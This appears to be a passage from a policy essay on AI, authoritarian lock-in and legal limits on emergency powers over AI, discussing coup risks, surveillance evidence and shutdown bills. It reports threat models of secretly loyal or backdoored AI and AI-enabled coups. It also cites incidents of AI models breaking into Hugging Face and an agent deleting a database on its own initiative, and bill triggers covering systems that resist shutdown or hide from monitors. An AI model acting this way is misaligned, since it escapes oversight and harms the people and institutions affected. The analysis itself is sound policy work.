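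Coups happen because a ruler depends on people who can turn against him. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, point out that a regime could prevent such coups if AI systems took over the work of its soldiers and security forces and reliably shared its goals. But these systems might make another kind of coup easier, since anyone who gained control of their software could take over an army at once. Such a coup would replace the ruler without making his subjects freer.

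Revolts also depend on soldiers, because a crowd has a much better chance when they refuse to shoot. In South Korea in 2024, some soldiers hesitated. In Iran, the government had installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke its dress code. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people. This is reassuring about AI cameras but much less so about AI soldiers, because the regime relied on men who were willing to fire, and AI soldiers could replace them.

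A leader's death creates a succession problem, and the next leader may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, while succession matters more in regimes stable enough to outlast their founders. AI might lengthen a ruler's life by speeding up medical research. It might also make his death matter less, if AI systems kept pursuing his goals.

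Outside pressure can end a dictatorship through invasion, as it ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. It can also come from the example of other countries. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A single country under emergency rule would still be exposed to such pressure. AI would remove it only if one state or alliance dominated the world, or if nearly every state became authoritarian.

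### The argument for lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could prevent all these endings. By AGI they mean AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They have to show that a regime could preserve its goals, get its staff to keep pursuing them, and defend itself against everyone else.

Past regimes preserved their goals in documents, which don't cover questions the writers never considered. An AGI could learn the founders' views in great detail and judge new situations as they would have. The regime could keep copies in many places, so that no local accident would destroy them all, and use the copies to correct one another's errors. If each copy independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001% of the time.

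A regime would find it hard to keep the goals of its AI staff fixed, because the systems have to keep learning about the world and their goals might shift as they learn. For an important decision, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system, whose goals would have had no chance to shift, and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also test its AI workers in simulated crises, reset them often, or have many of them vote. A very cautious regime could ban any line of thought that seemed likely to change their values, but this would end progress in philosophy and perhaps in technology.

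The regime would then have to defend itself. If it already had uncontested military and economic power, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered its opponents. It could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction or founding a rival power. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

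Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Their argument needs several assumptions besides AGI, including that somebody wants such a regime and that researchers solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They think solving a fairly easy version would be enough, because a dominant regime could use slow, expensive methods and would not need AI much smarter than people. If nobody solved the problem, they expect that AI systems with their own goals would end up in charge, which would not free the regime's subjects.

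They consider the arguments about preserving goals and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AI staff would stay faithful. That doubt seems justified. Voting works well against random errors, but copies of one model are likely to share flaws, so a hundred of them could make the same mistake. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), published a year before the longer argument appeared, Holden Karnofsky also called lock-in one of the weakest points in his series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history.

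The assumption of dominance fits emergency rule least well. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up the institution and arm it, while a president who takes emergency powers after an AI disaster starts with one country, and other governments could oppose him. But Finnveden and colleagues also observe that a regime would not need to be perfectly stable from the start. It could first invest enough to be secure for a few decades, then use those decades to make itself secure for centuries. This matters more for emergency rule than the trillion-year figure, because a ruler who only wanted to rule until his death might build most of what a permanent regime would need.

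### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might take over a country with AI that surpassed the best human experts at things like weapons design, hacking and political strategy. It describes three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. An AI disaster could contribute to each.

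Openly loyal AI would free a leader from having to persuade people. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all twenty obey is only 12% (0.9²⁰). If AI systems that always obeyed replaced fifteen of them, the chance would rise to 59% (0.9⁵). Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do, but a leader could still gain a great deal long before replacing everyone.

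Davidson and colleagues expect there to be pressure to make military and government AI follow the law. They worry that this pressure would weaken in a crisis, when a head of state might use emergency powers to deploy AI quickly with little oversight. An AI disaster would add another reason to rush, because human staff might be too slow to stop a system that acts in seconds. In one of their scenarios, a government trains military robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, which would be easy to leave vague in a hurry.

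Secretly loyal AI would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might tell its research AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors until some of them were running military equipment. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that developers could already train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover.

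A disaster could make a hidden loyalty in an AI system harder to find. A government might merge the leading developers into one secret project for security. Fewer people would then see how the project trained its models, and no outside group would have AI good enough to audit them. In the report's longest scenario, the director of such a project replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him, has those systems build the same loyalty into every later system, and eventually has combat robots surround the White House.

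Exclusive access to advanced AI would give a few people far better advice and far more labour than anyone else had. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and never slept would do a month's thinking every day. After a disaster, officials would have good reason to withdraw dangerous models from the public, and leaders could exempt themselves on grounds of national security. A mild example occurred in June 2026, when for four days the only outside organizations that could use Mythos 5 were those on the commerce secretary's list. Many people at many organizations still had the model, however, so access was far less concentrated than if one person alone had it.

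The report doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and its scenarios show only that such coups are conceivable. All three risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to rely heavily on AI. AI has improved a lot since then, especially at hacking, but no country has an army that could function without human soldiers.

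### The human limits on a president

AI could give a president a lot of power without a coup. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limits on American presidents have been practical. A president can't read what nearly three million employees write, and officials who dislike an order can delay it or misunderstand it on purpose. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders in the White House "and nothing will happen".

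Rozenshtein thinks AI removes this friction. In early 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation by email, and its cost-cutting team used an AI model to sort the replies. The same tools could search every official message for signs of dissent. Officials could also train a model on a president's speeches and orders and use it to check each memo against his likely wishes, even on matters as minor as individual wetlands permits.

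He describes four other ways AI would extend presidential power. It could detect every violation of a law, such as every overstayed visa, even though Congress had set the penalties expecting officials to pursue only the serious cases. It could flood public debate with government messages tailored to each reader. In national security, it could act within seconds, and secrecy and the complexity of the models would hide how it acted from Congress. And because foreign attackers would have AI too, the threat could justify a permanent emergency. In his example, an AI attack on the power grid ends within 48 hours, but the network monitoring that the president orders in response stays in place for the next crisis.

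In a May 2026 Lawfare article, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter add an economic reason. Most of today's wealth consists of people's skills, which no government can easily gather into one place. Data centres and model weights are much easier to control, so AI should favour whichever branch of government can act with the most unity.

Rozenshtein says that all this is possible with today's tools or will be within a few years. His claim is most plausible for monitoring, where he reports that an AI video system lets twenty military analysts do work that used to take 2,000. It is less plausible for obedience, because an official who learns that a memo conflicts with the president's wishes can still refuse to change it, and somebody then has to fire and replace him. Rozenshtein also says that courts defer to presidents almost automatically in an emergency, but four months after his lecture, the Supreme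 Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs.

In a reply titled *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) expects the greater change to come from a single model that advises the president using classified and unclassified information from across the government. Most current rules on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which don't bind the president. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would still apply, and presidential records law might require the president to keep the model's advice. DiNapoli also warns that a sycophantic model could become an echo chamber. The president might then become more powerful but less well informed.

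A president who controls the bureaucracy perfectly can still lose an election, so Rozenshtein's argument applies more to how much harm a ruler could do in office than to whether anyone could remove him. But such control could also make him harder to remove, because officials who might have refused to help rig an election would find it harder to resist unnoticed.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

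In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence on whether AI already strengthens an authoritarian government. They used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, in the northeastern province of Heilongjiang, was for a system covering at least 30 million people.

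They first compared each local area with itself over time and found that unrest leads the police to buy more AI. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) was followed by a rise in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A growing city might have more protests and more police spending without one causing the other, so they also looked at only the unrest that the weather could explain. Thunder and rain affect whether people take to the streets on a day when protests are happening elsewhere, but they give the police no separate reason to buy software. Unrest explained by the weather had an even larger effect on purchases.

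It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most AI in the most restless places. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how areas with different amounts of police AI responded to weather that tends to bring on protest. Leaving out the terms that adjust for place, time and local conditions, they estimated:

unrest = 0.92 × protest weather − 0.23 × (protest weather × police AI)

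In areas with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in weather that favours protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police AI was one standard deviation above average, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect was reduced by about half, but cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which suggests that police use of the technology mattered, not just having a modern local government.

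Facial recognition may also make a ruler less dependent on people. Police departments that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Within two years of a first security contract in a restless area, the companies selling the technology had produced about ten more software products, including commercial ones, than they otherwise would have, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore think repression and innovation can sustain each other.

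The estimate of how far AI dampens protest is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. AI was also not randomly distributed across areas, although the result held when the researchers accounted for past unrest, police hiring and local politicians' career incentives. They say they don't attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

In later work on trade, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had domestic unrest. That shows demand for the technology more than it shows success. A rougher test of its success came in November 2022, after the study's data end, when protests against Covid-19 controls broke out in many Chinese cities. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks. The surveillance system had made local protests less frequent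 but did not prevent this national one, though the authorities later detained some of the participants.

### Why prediction is difficult for autocrats

Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute such failures to what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who will cause trouble gives each person a score, and officials must choose the score at which to act. Setting it too high means missing real opponents, but setting it too low means punishing many innocent people, who become angry and learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe.

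The dilemma is severe because organizers are rare. In a city of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organizing against the government, a system that catches 90% of the organizers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would point to an organizer. The table compares this system with a stricter threshold and with a better model. The error rates are illustrative.

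| System | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 900 | 100 | about 100,000 |
| High threshold (catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 400 | 600 | about 1,000 |
| Better model (catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 900 | 100 | about 1,000 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian are only partly right that better AI will not remove the problem. They say no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. That arithmetic holds for any given error rate, but better AI can lower the error rate, which eliminates 99% of the false alarms in the table. A government could also check each alarm before acting on it. A second system with the same accuracy but independent information would cut the low-threshold list to 810 organizers and about 1,000 innocent people. Even human checks might be feasible. At four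 hours per alarm, about 200 officers could check the full low-threshold list in a year, although a new list every week would require more than 10,000. AI systems that could read messages and follow up leads would greatly reduce the labor needed for those checks.

Their other reasons are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. Local officials hide or exaggerate unrest depending on whether their superiors demand stability or vigilance. A more capable model trained on misleading data will still make mistakes, and a second check that uses the same data will repeat them. No model can reliably identify people who haven't yet decided to protest, and many of those who protested in November 2022 had probably never organized anything.

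The dilemma also assumes that false alarms harm the government. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes reports on China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that links identity cards to physical characteristics and looks for signs of instability. Officials have sometimes acted on its results despite uncertainty. They used the system in Xinjiang against a mostly Muslim minority with almost no means of retaliating, so the state could tolerate many errors. A government that did the same to its whole population would take a much greater risk.

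An autocrat can benefit from exaggerating what surveillance can do, because citizens who believe that cameras see everything will censor themselves even if that isn't true. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching. They think the bluff is fragile, because fear can turn to anger once people see the system fail, as it did when officials in Zhengzhou turned bank customers' health codes red. The bluff also hides discontent from the ruler, who may learn of it only when crowds gather.

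### What present systems can do

Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI is good at finding a person whose face is already on file. In 2019, Moscow's metro surveillance identified Nikolay Glukhin after he staged a solo protest. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had already stopped recognizing the court. Current systems can therefore considerably help a government target known opposition leaders, without having to predict anything.

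Democracies have much of the same equipment as autocracies, so a new emergency government in a democracy might have little to build. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, including number-plate readers and vans with facial recognition. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that help authoritarian practices, such as pooled administrative data and human reviewers who did not do their job. Systems run by many separate bodies were also a danger, because nobody was clearly responsible for them.

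Even so, emergency rule backed by present AI could still end in the most common ways. AI can help a ruler watch his generals, but he still needs generals, and they need soldiers. Preventing coups and revolts would take AI that could do the work of an army and a civil service and would obey one person. Keeping a ruler's goals in force after his death, or shutting out foreign pressure, would take even more. With present technology, the evidence gives little reason to raise the 10% in the five-step example much. With the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues describe, 50% could be a reasonable guess for a government that no foreign power could challenge.

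The timing of a disaster therefore matters. Suppose a government takes a power to monitor AI use after an early disaster, and each year has a 5% chance of giving it up. If AI capable of replacing soldiers and officials arrives five years later, there is a 77% chance that the power will still be in force. If it takes twenty years, the chance is 36%. Opponents can still remove a new power through elections, the courts and soldiers' reluctance to enforce it. They may find this much harder if they wait until AI can replace soldiers and officials.

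## Legal limits on emergency powers over AI

Legal limits can make emergency powers easier to take back. Many lawyers and legislators think it is best to write both the powers and the limits before a disaster, when officials are calmer. Nobody knows at that point which party will be the first to use the powers, so each party has a reason to limit them.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, applies this argument to AI. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu (2026) writes in *AI is already too powerful*. He points to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, when officials had to use a trade law that let them either do nothing or force a shutdown with worldwide effects. Kevin Frazier, who distrusts emergency powers, agrees about the timing. He found that 35 state constitutions contain Cold War clauses on keeping government running after an attack. Legislatures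 have rarely used them, so courts have never settled what triggers them or what they permit. Frazier wants scholars to interpret these clauses, and ideally states to amend them, before an emergency occurs.

Canada is a good example of drafting emergency law early. In October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped two people, its government used the 1914 War Measures Act to arrest nearly 500 people. Parliament replaced that law in 1988, in peacetime, with an Emergencies Act that defines several kinds of emergency and requires a prompt vote in Parliament and a public inquiry afterwards. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government renews it. The government first used the act in February 2022, against truckers who had blockaded central Ottawa, and gave up the powers after nine days.

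Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 is the main counterexample to the idea that limits written in advance will hold. It let the president rule by decree when public order was seriously disturbed, and let parliament cancel any decree by simple majority. When parliament canceled one in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved parliament the same day and soon reissued the decree. The limit failed because the constitution also let the president dissolve the body that enforced it.

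Officials may also use an emergency power more often if it is already written into law than if they have to improvise one. If they used it three times as often, writing it in advance would still be safer as long as each use were less than a third as likely as an improvised one to leave lasting powers behind. Whether the risk per use would fall that far depends on the limits placed on the power.

### A defined trigger

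A trigger is the set of facts that must exist before officials may legally act. The National Emergencies Act, which governs emergency declarations by the US president, doesn't define an emergency, and judges have been very reluctant to decide whether one exists. The Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in 2026 because the statute he invoked didn't authorize them, without deciding whether the trade deficit was an emergency.

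Tighter wording in emergency laws helps, but the official who wants the power usually also decides whether the conditions for using it are met. Canada's emergency law requires a threat to national security that no other law can deal with. A public inquiry concluded that the truckers' blockade met this test, but a federal judge disagreed.

Choosing a trigger for emergency powers is also harder with AI. A trigger based on harm, such as ten deaths, is easy to check but may be met too late. Officials can act in time if the trigger is based on risk, but outsiders can't easily check it because the evidence will be a disputed judgement about what a model could do. A reasonable compromise would be to allow only short orders under a risk-based trigger, and to require evidence of actual harm, or a vote, for anything longer.

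### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. The idea goes back at least to the Roman Republic, where a dictator could hold office for at most six months, until Sulla and then Caesar ignored the limit.

The figures on renewal are patchy, but most suggest that legislatures usually keep powers that are due to expire. Congress attached a sunset to sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then in 2006 made fourteen permanent and extended the other two. Common Cause, an American campaign group, reported in 1982 that states with sunset laws for their agencies had abolished roughly one in five of the agencies they had reviewed. Those were mostly ordinary boards and commissions, with no security threat to justify them, so the rate for security powers is probably lower.

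Temporary emergency laws in the United Kingdom have become permanent or been replaced by permanent ones. Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act of 1922, which allowed internment without trial, was meant to last a year. The Northern Irish parliament renewed it annually until 1928, then for five years, then made it permanent. The British Parliament passed a temporary terrorism law within days of the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974 and kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2000.

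Legislators sometimes refuse to extend emergency powers. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons voted 159 to 124 against extending two counterterrorism powers enacted in 2001, one of which let police arrest people to prevent an attack. Officials had hardly used either. Parliament restored both in 2013, which suggests that even a refusal may be temporary.

Frequent renewal votes aren't enough on their own. If legislators renew a power 98% of the time, it has an 82% chance of surviving ten votes (0.98¹⁰). If they renew it 90% of the time, the chance is 35%. Adding more expiry dates therefore does much less than making renewal harder to win or giving legislators better evidence about whether the power has worked. A sunset clause can also do harm at the start if nervous legislators accept a harsher power because they believe it is temporary.

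### A vote to continue

In 1976 Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency declared by the president through a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and which takes effect without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ended that power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had let Jagdish Chadha remain in the United States after he overstayed his student visa, and the House of Representatives had passed a resolution overruling the judge. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

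The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president, so that provision was invalid under this reasoning. Congress amended the act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Under the original act, those votes would have ended it. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

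*Chadha* still allows Congress to reverse the default by passing a law that ends every emergency after 30 days unless both houses vote to continue it. Members of both parties have proposed this.

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman would go further. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written in response to September 11, he proposed letting a president act alone for only a week or two. A majority of the legislature could then approve the emergency for two months. Two more months would require 60%, the next two 70%, and every extension after that 80%. The table applies these thresholds to the 435 seats of the House, assuming every member votes.

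| Rule | Votes needed to continue | Votes needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, if the president objects to ending it | none | 290, plus 67 senators |
| Expiry unless a majority renews | 218 | 218 |
| Ackerman, 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Ackerman, 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Ackerman, 80% | 348 | 88 |

Today 146 House members loyal to the president can keep an emergency going against everyone else in Congress, whereas under Ackerman's scheme 88 opponents could end it after about half a year. He expected the rising thresholds to influence presidents from the beginning, since a president who knows a small minority will soon hold a veto has reason to keep that minority informed and to plan for the emergency to end.

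South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which the first extension of a state of emergency needs a majority and later ones need 60%. The government did not need these votes during Covid-19 because it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend the powers a month at a time. It kept them for two years. So an escalator works only if it covers every law that officials could use instead.

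Ackerman's rule also fails where one party dominates. President Bukele's party holds 54 of the 60 seats in El Salvador's legislature, or 90%, which is enough to pass Ackerman's highest threshold. It also matters whether the rule counts a share of the votes cast or of all members. France's second extension of its 2015 emergency passed the National Assembly by 212 to 31, which was 87% of the deputies who voted but only 37% of all 577.

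Ackerman designed his scheme for terrorist attacks, after which the government briefly needs extra power to prevent a second strike and reassure the public. A danger from AI might last for decades, and it would be reckless to let 88 people end controls that were still preventing a catastrophe. The scheme does allow lasting controls, but supporters would have to pass them through Congress as ordinary legislation, with hearings and amendments, within a few months. The greater weakness is that the next simple majority could repeal a scheme enacted by statute. Only a constitutional amendment would bind Congress, and that is extremely hard to pass.

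### Court review

Judges can stop an unlawful order, but they are often slow to do so. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952, a district judge blocked him after three weeks, and the Supreme Court ruled against him after eight weeks. The ruling against Trump's tariffs took about ten months, and the Canadian judge's ruling on the truckers came almost two years after the government gave up its emergency powers. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days, less time than any of these rulings took.

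The usefulness of judicial review depends on whether the order stays in force while the court considers it, and on who has the burden of proof. A company that must prove its model is safe will probably lose, because nobody can yet prove that about a frontier model. But if the government must prove that the model is dangerous, it will sometimes have to leave a dangerous model running.

Judges also review a shutdown order only if someone asks them to. Anthropic chose to negotiate in June, and other companies with government contracts to protect may do the same. Congress could address this by requiring a judge to review every shutdown order, whether or not the company objects. The added burden would be small, since such orders should be rare.

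### A bar on other uses

A law can forbid officials from using an emergency power, or the information it produces, for anything except the emergency. Australia's criminal penalty for misusing contact-tracing data seems to have worked, but Singapore's ministerial assurances did not.

Legislators can lift a legal bar on using personal information in a later emergency. American law kept individual census answers confidential until March 1942, when Congress removed the protection for war purposes. The historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. People had answered the 1940 census under a promise of confidentiality that Congress was free to break. The only sure protection is for the government not to hold the information, or to delete it early.

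Laws that grant emergency powers over AI should above all forbid governments from using them selectively. A government with the power to shut down dangerous models could use it to shut down a critic's model, or to cut off a rival campaign's access to AI while the governing party kept its own.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The draft is dated July 13, before the break-in became public. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from commercial AI systems whose training would cost over $100 million in computing. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow, restrict or switch off those systems.

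The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use that ability after any of four kinds of incident outside testing:

- A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
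- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second kind is specific, but the last is very broad. Lieu's op-ed mentions an AI agent that deleted a software company's database in April to fix a problem on its own initiative. That might qualify if the agent ran on a large enough system. The exclusion for testing, however, could make the bill too narrow. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a lawyer could argue that the bill would not have covered the break-in.

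An order has to be proportionate to the incident, and the secretary has to report it to Congress. But the order has no expiry date and needs no vote to continue. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, while the order remains in force. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. That is about a quarter of daily revenue for a company that takes in $30 billion a year, so few companies would defy one for long.

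The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to suspend any account or user that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of "a violation of law", and an emergency order can include this step. A court might require a connection with the incident, but limiting the clause to accounts involved in the incident would be safer, because denying AI to particular people could help a government entrench itself. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom of information requests, so outsiders would struggle to find out who had been cut off.

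### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a broader bill, with published safety plans, annual audits and licensed outside evaluators for the largest developers. The bill's emergency power would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon.

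A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to give its reasons and state what the company must do to have it lifted. The secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at an expedited hearing, and the company could then go to court.

| Limit | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
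|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, one very broad | Finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | None | 45 or 90 days, renewable |
| Vote to continue | None | None |
| Court review | After the order | After the order, with an earlier hearing at which the government must justify it |
| Bar on other uses | None | Partial |

The partial bar forbids federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. It seems aimed at improvised orders like the one in June. If it had been law then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to explain the order. The 45-day limit would not have mattered, because he lifted the controls sooner. A future secretary could try to avoid the rule by citing a different reason, such as foreign trade.

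The expiry dates are a weak limit because the same person makes each new finding. One provisional order and four final ones would keep a model offline for 405 days without a vote in Congress. The trigger is also loosely defined. The summary defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one. Read literally, a present risk of a distant disaster might be enough to justify an order. Requiring the harm itself to be imminent would fix this.

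Still, the FRONTIER Act is the better of the two on these tests. Adding a congressional vote after the first 90-day order would close its largest gap while letting the secretary act within hours.

### Other proposals and where they stand

Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*, reports a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's. But the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This requirement is the strongest protection against abuse in any of the proposals, and it comes from a company that such orders would restrain. Going to court first might be too slow, however. American judges can issue temporary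 orders within hours, but a model attacking a power grid could do a lot of damage in that time. Letting officials act at once but requiring them to go to a judge within two days would keep most of the protection.

California may act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that included a kill switch in 2024, but in September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new rules that revived the idea, according to Kuang (2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would let the state order an immediate shutdown of dangerous models in an emergency, require independent testing at every stage of development, and allow the state to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect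 Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office.

Legislators in Sacramento will therefore have to decide what counts as an emergency and how long an order may last. Unlike Congress, they are not bound by *Chadha*, which concerns the federal constitution, and California law already lets them end a governor's state of emergency by a resolution that the governor cannot veto. They could apply the same rule to shutdown orders. However, they never used this power to end Newsom's Covid-19 emergency, which lasted almost three years.

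Congress has passed none of the federal bills. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Senators negotiated over a separate draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The Senate also blocked a bill by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, that would have made developers install a shutdown mechanism (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026).

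Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both houses, and Trump has said he would veto their legislation. However, AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree.

### Who decides, and when

Klaassen and Frazier complained in October 2026 that it was unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The two House bills, which Lieu and Obernolte had introduced three months earlier, partly answer the first and last questions by naming the secretary of homeland security and listing conditions. The secretary would legally make the decision, but serves at the president's pleasure. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch.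 Even if Democrats trust the next president more, the power would pass to the one after that.

Lieu replies that the response would be graduated, with shutdown as a last resort, and that two other agencies would have to be consulted. He compares the power to food and car recalls, which few people see as a step towards tyranny. The comparison is fair, but it supports tighter limits than his bill contains, because a company that the Food and Drug Administration orders to recall food is entitled to a hearing within two days. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, replies instead that no law now guarantees that companies can switch off their own systems. That is a good argument for requiring a shutdown mechanism, and it doesn't depend on who in government may order its use.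 Congress could pass that requirement at once and take longer to decide who may order a shutdown.

Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down. He prefers mandatory monitoring. The incidents of 2026 mostly support his view on shutdown, since the companies involved could still stop their models. But monitoring everyone's use of AI is the power most likely to outlast an emergency and the easiest to use against an opposition, so a narrow shutdown power that expires may be less dangerous.

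None of these limits would help if officials could not carry out an order. Colgan and colleagues at Brown University looked for a fast, lawful way to cut the power to a runaway AI system, and officials still lack one. A government that discovered this during a disaster would want wider powers and would have no time to write limits on them.

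## Limits on how governments and companies use AI

A legal limit on emergency powers works only if people enforce it. Courts can take months to strike down an unlawful order, and until then the limit depends on officials and soldiers refusing to carry it out. Several South Korean commanders refused orders during the martial law crisis of 2024, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. If AI systems did those commanders' jobs and obeyed every instruction, almost nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order, even if the law stayed the same.

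Replacing officials with AI systems would also weaken the threat of punishment. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, imagines a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the relevant American law covers only persons and the state is often immune.

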